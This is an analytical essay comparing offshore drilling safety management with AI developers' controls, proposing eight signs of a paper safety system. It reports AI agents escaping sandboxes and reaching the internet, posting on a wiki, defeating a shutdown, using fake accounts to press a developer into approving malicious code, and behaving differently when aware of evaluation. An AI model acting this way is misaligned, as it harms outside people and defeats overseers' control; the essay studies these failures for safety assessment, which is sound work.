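Both sides agree that OpenAI left out its product safeguards, but they disagree about whether the remaining precautions were reasonable. The unknown flaws support OpenAI's case, since a careful company could have missed them. The warnings of May and June support California's case more strongly, because by then staff had seen models reach the internet. Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be harder, because the people who knew about the shared notes were apparently not in charge of the response, although that does little to excuse the company.

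The two accounts also conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to California, OpenAI claims it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes its own alert on 19 July, followed by an investigation and a call to Hugging Face the next day. Internal records should settle which account is correct. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

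### Did the controls work, or arrive too late?

The favourable reading is that both companies found serious faults, published embarrassing details and gave up valuable training time. Since nobody was hurt, SB 53 probably did not require them to report most of these incidents. OpenAI also caught some problems early. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw new kinds of failure while trying out a long-running model. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

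A company's own incident reports are weaker evidence when outsiders report first, and a company that describes one incident in detail can still leave out others. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

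Most of the new controls came only after the old ones had failed. The same was true of safety cases in Britain and SEMS in the United States, and it does not make a control useless. OpenAI's monitors were more than paperwork in July, because they worked where it used them. Its mistake was to leave them off a dangerous test. Its incident response was closer to paperwork, because responders understood much of the problem on 27 June but the test continued.

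On balance, the record since July suggests that the controls had serious gaps and are improving under pressure, more at detecting trouble than at stopping it. The pauses show that managers were willing to accept delays to make repairs, but not that the repairs worked. The best public test of that so far is the September escape, when the alarm worked but the shutdown did not. The stricter rules BP wrote after Texas City had still not reached the Deepwater Horizon five years later, whereas OpenAI's August improvements had reached at least part of its training within five weeks.

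## Signs that separate a working system from a paper one

The Deepwater Horizon had every certificate it needed, but so did well-run rigs that never had an accident, so a certificate is poor evidence of whether a company's safety management system works or exists only on paper. A better sign would appear much more often in paper systems than in working ones and would be hard to fake. The offshore and AI cases suggest eight candidates, although nobody has measured how reliable any of them is.

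### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 companies have safety management systems, of which 100 are paper systems and 900 are working ones. Auditors certify 95 per cent of the paper systems and 99 per cent of the working ones. Inspectors find overdue safety-critical work in 80 per cent of the paper systems and 20 per cent of the working ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

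| Companies | Paper systems | Working systems | Chance that the system is a paper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With a certificate | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| Without a certificate | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| With overdue critical work | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Without overdue critical work | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

A certificate lowers the chance that a company has a paper system only from 10 to 9.6 per cent, because nearly every company gets one. Overdue critical work raises the chance from 10 to 31 per cent. That is far from proof, since 180 of the 260 companies with overdue work have working systems. A missing certificate is a slightly stronger sign of a paper system than overdue work, but only 14 companies in 1,000 lack one.

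Combining signs helps if they are independent. If such a second sign had the same rates as overdue maintenance, 64 paper systems and 36 working ones would show both, and the chance that a system showing both was a paper one would be 64 per cent, up from 31 per cent with one sign. But a staff shortage could cause both overdue maintenance and missed drills. If the two always occurred together, finding the second would leave the chance at 31 per cent. An assessor will therefore learn more by looking in different parts of a company than by collecting further examples of overdue maintenance.

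### What happens to a fault after someone finds it

The age of outstanding safety-critical repairs, and whether the same faults return, matter more than the total number of outstanding repairs, because every large organisation has some. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP's next audit again found faults that Transocean had reported as closed. An employee of an AI developer could check which of the actions managers agreed after the last incident are late, and whether the same failure has happened since. An outsider can make a rougher check using published incident reports. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, July and September 2026, so the failure recurred even though engineers repaired flaws in between.

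A company can fake a good record by marking safety actions as closed without completing them, extending their deadlines or reclassifying them as less urgent. To catch this, someone who is not responsible for the actions has to retest a few of the closed ones, which BP had not done.

Companies also need a current list of the protections they have switched off, with a reason and an end date for each. People disable protections for sensible reasons, such as repairs or false alarms, but BP's auditors found that nobody on the Deepwater Horizon could account for the alarms the crew had overridden. At an AI developer, the list would cover tests that need a model without its product safeguards, jobs that run without monitoring and sandboxes with a live internet connection.

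Such a list is most useful for spotting dangerous combinations. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI could defend allowing internet access or running the model without those safeguards, but the two decisions together left little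 to stop the model from affecting people outside the exercise.

A list of disabled protections is easy to write and then let go out of date. An assessor can test it by picking a running job, checking which protections are off, and looking for them on the list. Outsiders will rarely see the list, but they can ask how many exemptions are open and how old the oldest one is.

Assessors also have to share their findings with each other. ABS never told DNV, which certified Transocean's safety management, that the Deepwater Horizon had flooded. After the AISI incident, by contrast, AISI published an account in August and a further report in October, released alongside Anthropic's analysis. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Readers can compare the two accounts,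 which they couldn't do if a confidentiality clause had kept one of them private.

A developer can imitate this kind of openness if it controls what its assessors see or write. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) evaluated the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR took no payment, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, so readers can allow for it. An outsider could ask any developer whether its assessors may publish without approval and whether they may talk to each other.

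### What people know and what they dare to report

The Deepwater Horizon's crew held its fire drills at the same hour every week, and the person ashore who was supposed to monitor safety could not explain how the company complied with the ISM Code. An assessor visiting an AI developer could ask whoever is on call at three in the morning which jobs they may stop, how they would stop them and whose permission they need. Better still, the assessor could order the shutdown of a running job without warning and time it. OpenAI announced a 35-second halt system in November, but a drill would also have to measure how long people take to decide to use it.

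Managers can make drill results look better too, by leaking the date, picking a job that nobody minds losing, or reporting only the fastest result. If a company has never had a drill go wrong, its drills are probably too easy. An outsider should ask for the slowest drill time and the reason for it.

Whether staff report problems without fear is harder to measure. Lloyd's Register found widespread fear of reprisal when it surveyed Transocean's staff shortly before the blowout. The evidence on AI developers is much weaker. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt risky. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than people who train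 frontier models. As reasons for keeping quiet, some 42 per cent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, much as North Sea contractors feared being told they were "not required back", and 40 per cent cited fear of losing shares in their company.

Resignations are ambiguous evidence. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays press reports, mentions that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets,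 but their colleagues may still become more cautious, especially if they do not know the details.

The history of one unwelcome report would be better evidence than a survey. An assessor could find out what a junior employee wrote, who read it, what changed and whether the employee still works at the company. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the shared notes in June, and there is no sign that they were afraid to say so, but the test continued. A company can easily set up a hotline that nobody trusts, or set a target for the number of reports that staff can meet with trivial ones.

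### What managers reassess, measure and give up

BP and Transocean changed their plan for abandoning the Macondo well five times in the final week, and investigators found no record of a risk review, according to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*. An employee at an AI developer could pick a recent change, such as giving an agent internet access or letting it run for days instead of hours, and look for a risk assessment dated before the change. Outsiders can compare the dates of model updates with those of published evaluations.

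People can fill in and date a form correctly without thinking about the risk. Under the industry guidance behind the American offshore rule, companies should see that people "consider" human factors, but the Chemical Safety Board points out that a company could consider them, do nothing and still comply. An assessor should therefore ask how many reviews led somebody to reject or alter a change. If 200 reviews in a row led to no rejections or alterations, either the changes were all trivial or nobody was really reviewing them.

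It also matters which hazards a company measures. Transocean's 2004 risk assessment for the Deepwater Horizon made 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety, and none addressed a blowout or gas entering the riser, EHS Today reports. In the year of the disaster, Transocean's injury score was zero, but its score on a second measure still let top managers collect safety bonuses. BP and Transocean had also won 15 government safety awards under criteria that concentrated on personal safety.

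The AI equivalent of an injury rate might be the share of rude or dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. That share is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure whether a research model can escape its sandbox. Better measures include the number of containment failures, the share of internal work that monitors cover and the hours between the first warning and the shutdown. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing measures of danger with measures of control. For example, once a model can complete a given set of hacking tasks, monitors might have to catch a stated share of its attempts to escape. If they caught less than that, development would have to stop until they met the target.

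Companies can manipulate these measures by choosing easy tests or defining incidents narrowly. Transocean's count of six serious kicks, for example, left out the other 65. Insiders can check whether anyone's bonus depends on the figures. If it does, people will take the figures more seriously but also have a reason to manipulate them.

The last sign is that managers have stopped valuable work before an accident. The offshore evidence mostly shows work not being stopped, since no one on the Deepwater Horizon used the company's stop-work rule in response to the rig's condition. In a more favourable example from Britain, an operator preparing a safety case paid for expensive changes to its pipework without waiting for a fire. Among AI developers, the clearest examples are OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponement of its next training run.

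Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company gave up by pausing. It might announce a delay to something that was already late, or pause a project it cared little about. Employees who know the original schedule can judge this better. A pause is also easier to check when managers publish the conditions for ending it. AISI did this after its own incident, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten internet access, monitor tests in real time and reconsider how it designed them. By October it had made those changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI paused only after an incident, its pause does not count as this sign, but a developer could use the same method before an accident.

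### Testing the signs against hindsight

Investigators already know that a rig has exploded when they choose what to emphasise. Dekker (2002) argues that they should work out why people's actions made sense at the time, instead of judging them in hindsight. A late repair seems ominous after an accident, but the engineer who postponed it may have seen a hundred like it.

Two safeguards are to ask whether anybody recorded the defect before the accident and whether the same defect existed where there was no disaster.

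| Sign of a paper system | When someone recorded the evidence | Evidence from rigs and platforms without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Old or recurring safety-critical faults | Before, in BP's 2009 audit | British inspectors found large backlogs on platforms that kept operating |
| No reliable list of disabled protections | Before, in the same audit | Every rig in Transocean's fleet reportedly had the same ventilation override |
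| Findings that do not reach other assessors | After, when investigators compared the files | None |
| Duties that people cannot explain or perform | Partly before, in the crew's drill reports | None |
| Fear of reporting | Before, in the March 2010 survey | The survey covered several Transocean sites |
| Changes without reassessment | Mostly after, from emails and interviews | The Deepwater Horizon's crew had used at least six versions of the negative test without a blowout |
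| Measures that leave out major hazards | Before, in bonus schemes and award criteria | The whole US offshore industry concentrated on personal safety |
| No work stopped at real cost | After, from the lack of any record | None, because few people count stoppages that may have prevented an accident |

Five of the eight defects were also present in places that had no disaster, and there is no comparison for the other three. This is a serious weakness in the evidence. If the ventilation override was standard across the fleet, it cannot explain why the Deepwater Horizon exploded when its sister rigs did not. Britain has not had a second Piper Alpha, despite the poor condition of many of its platforms.

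The result of the invented example depends heavily on the missing rates. In that example, 20 per cent of working systems had overdue critical work. If the real figure were 60 per cent, 540 working systems and 80 paper ones would have overdue work. Finding some would then raise the chance of a paper system only from 10 to 13 per cent, which would make the sign little more useful than the certificate.

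The signs are meant to identify paper systems, not to predict explosions. A paper system can last for years without an accident, so some of the rigs that never exploded may have had paper systems. To find the missing rates, researchers would therefore need a way to recognise working systems that relies on neither the signs nor the accident record.

False closures deserve more weight than a backlog of any particular size, because these problems affect them less. When Transocean reported a fault as closed and the next audit found it still there, the company had failed by its own standard, whatever happened on other rigs. Hindsight is more likely to distort judgments about OpenAI's test continuing after the alert of 27 June, because the on-call staff decided that the test could go on and may have had reasons that seemed good at the time.

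### Data that would give real rates

Regulators could choose a sample of rigs before anything goes wrong. One team of inspectors would record the eight signs on each rig. A second team, without seeing those results, would test the barriers unannounced and count the kicks that crews were slow to notice. Researchers could then compare how often each sign appeared on rigs whose barriers worked and on rigs whose barriers failed. Kicks and failed tests are common enough to study, unlike blowouts.

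The sample would have to be large. If inspectors visited 200 rigs and a tenth had paper systems, they would have only 20 examples. If 16 of those had overdue critical work, the true rate among paper systems could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Regulators in several countries would probably have to pool their records, including those for installations that have never had a serious accident. Researchers need these records most, and accident reports leave them out.

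AI developers could get useful figures much sooner than drilling companies, because they can repeat a test many times, which is impossible with a blowout. A developer could plant harmless faults at random, such as a program that imitates an agent trying to leave its sandbox, and record whether the monitors detected them, who responded and how long the shutdown took. It would also need to publish the number of runs along with the number of incidents. AISI's count of nine incidents is much more informative because it disclosed that there were 43 runs. Planted faults only measure how well a company detects the kinds of trouble its staff thought to plant.

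### Where the analogy weakens

Drilling engineers understand their main hazard well enough to have calculated afterwards what the pressure gauge at Macondo should have shown. AI researchers have no comparable figure for a model that is about to evade control. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The eight signs mostly concern how a company handles known faults and duties, so a company could do well on all of them and still meet a danger nobody had listed.

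AI systems also change faster than rigs. Most of what BP's auditors found in September 2009 was still true in April 2010. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra less than three months later, so an audit of one model may be out of date before anyone has fixed the problems it found. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during model development. An annual check of the signs would suit a rig better than an AI laboratory, which would need to repeat the quicker checks for each important model, starting before release.

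AI developers also set their own thresholds. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years for a single plane in constant flight. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had stated its tolerance for risk in such terms. Developers also revise their thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic updated those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good scientific reasons for such changes, but an assessor who only compares a company with its own rules cannot tell whether the company has become safer or relaxed its rules.

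The last difference has no real offshore equivalent. A blowout preventer works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may notice that somebody is testing it. In one pre-release test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly by examining the model's internal workings and scoring whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the scores were high enough to indicate such influence in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus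 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far to discount a good test result. Anthropic also concedes in its August report that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

People on rigs behave differently when they expect an inspection, which is why unannounced drills are useful. But offshore inspectors could always test the equipment directly, for example by pressing a button to see whether a valve closed. An AI model may itself behave differently when it is being inspected. As with people, assessors should give less weight to formal tests and more to records of what models did in ordinary work, and should compare the two. Even those records may become harder to use. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues,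 draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems could all become more difficult.

The signs that concern people and managers carry over best from offshore drilling to AI. Late repairs, frightened employees and unshared findings matter about as much whether the hazard is gas or software. Offshore experience is much less helpful for deciding whether the model itself is safe.

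### Whether the signs would become a ritual

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that AI developers should import these practices. They argue that checklists work in aviation because engineers understand the failures and crews can rehearse them, while AI research is less predictable. Staff who have to follow burdensome procedures that don't fit their work will perform them for show, then start skipping steps and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this habituation the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. British railway companies had already done something similar with safety cases. A list of eight signs could easily become another form to complete.

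The usual reply is that companies should adapt practices instead of copying them. Campos and colleagues borrow the general sequence of identifying, analysing and controlling risks from other industries, but carry it out with tests designed for AI. They also recommend doing most of the preparation before the final training run begins, so that it causes less delay. Robinson argues for borrowing more bluntly, writing that people who run nuclear plants know how to build in layers of backup and plan slowly enough that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster, and that AI companies do not.

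The critics are probably right about detailed checklists for research, since a procedure that suits this month's experiment may not suit the next one. Their argument is weaker against surprise shutdown drills, which a developer can run easily and which show at once whether the shutdown worked. It is also weaker against retesting closed repairs, which works much the same way in any industry. A developer could limit empty routine by recording what each check changed and dropping those that never change anything. It would have to make an exception for controls against rare disasters, because a shutdown system that nobody has needed for a year may still be essential. The developer should test such a system in a drill before deciding whether to remove it.
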